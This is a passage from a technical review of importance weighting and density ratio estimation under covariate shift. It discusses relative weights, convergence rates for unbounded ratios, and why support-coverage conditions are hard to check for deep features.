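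Relative weights don't solve the problem of test cases that are missing from the training data. A missing case has a well-defined relative weight of 1/α, but there is no training example to apply it to. When Fang and colleagues used relative weights in the dynamic method, accuracy was 81.7% on MNIST with the wider test support and 39.3% on Color-MNIST, close to the results with ordinary weights.

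### What theory guarantees for unbounded ratios

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, studied neural networks that estimate the ratio by least squares. (This is a different Xu from the one in the earlier section on networks that fit all their data.) They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the mean squared error of the weights falls at least as fast as n to the power −2β/(d + 2β), where d is the number of input dimensions and β measures how smooth the ratio is. The theorem has three main conditions:

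- The training support covers the test support.
- The ratio is smooth and grows no faster than a polynomial of the inputs.
- Very large weights and very large inputs are exponentially rare in training.

Even two normal distributions with different means violate these conditions, because their ratio grows exponentially.

The rate also gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows. With β = 2 and ten dimensions, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data. With 64 dimensions, the number of hidden-layer outputs in the network that Fang and colleagues used in 2020, it takes about 130,000 times as much. The bound is for the worst case, and real features may have far fewer effective dimensions.

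*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) allows heavier tails. Its method estimates the relative weight r with kernels, caps it slightly below 1/α, and converts it back to an ordinary weight:

w = (1 − α) r / (1 − αr)

The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors in r when r is near its limit. With α = ½, r = 1.90 gives a weight of 19, and r = 1.95 gives 39.

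The theorem assumes that the training distribution covers the test distribution, that the relative ratio is smooth, and that the training average of wᵐ is finite for some m above 2. The error bound is proportional to n to the power −(1 − 4/m) · ι/(2ι + 1), where ι measures smoothness, so it shrinks as n grows only if m is above 4. If the average is finite for every m, the rate comes arbitrarily close to n to the power −ι/(2ι + 1).

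Kernel regression with these weights learns nearly as fast as possible if the average is finite for every m and the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution is at least the number of labelled examples to the power 1 + 1/(2ι). With ι = 1 and the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10, that would be about 11 million test images, ignoring constants. Dynamic importance weighting is meant for far smaller test samples.

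Even a good estimate of the ratio may not be worth using. Xu and colleagues proved that under covariate shift, a flexible network trained without weights can do nearly as well on the test distribution as on the training distribution, if large values of the ratio are rare enough. In a simulation with five inputs, 3,000 training examples and little noise, the squared test error was 0.119 without weights, 0.193 with the true weights and 0.332 with estimated ones. This fits Shimodaira's result for correctly specified models.

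### Can one check the conditions for deep features?

One usually can't tell from samples whether the test distribution includes cases that the training distribution lacks, because a finite sample can't distinguish a case that never occurs in training from one that occurs once in a billion examples. Fang and colleagues add that tests for a difference between two samples are of little use here, because they give a positive result for any distribution shift, whether or not the support has changed.

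Features make the problem harder because they can merge different inputs and so hide a gap in coverage. If the training data cover the test data in the inputs, they also cover them in any fixed features, so a gap in the features is evidence of a gap in the inputs. But full coverage in the features doesn't show that the inputs are covered. In the square example of Johansson and colleagues, the training and test data don't overlap at all, but either coordinate alone hides this.

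The same is true of the conditions on large weights. Merging examples averages their true weights, so the largest weight can shrink but cannot grow. The weights computed from a network's features may all be below 10 even when the true weights have no upper limit.

The theorems also require the estimator's inputs to be fixed in advance. A classifier's features depend on the training data, and in dynamic importance weighting they change with every mini-batch, so neither theorem covers them.
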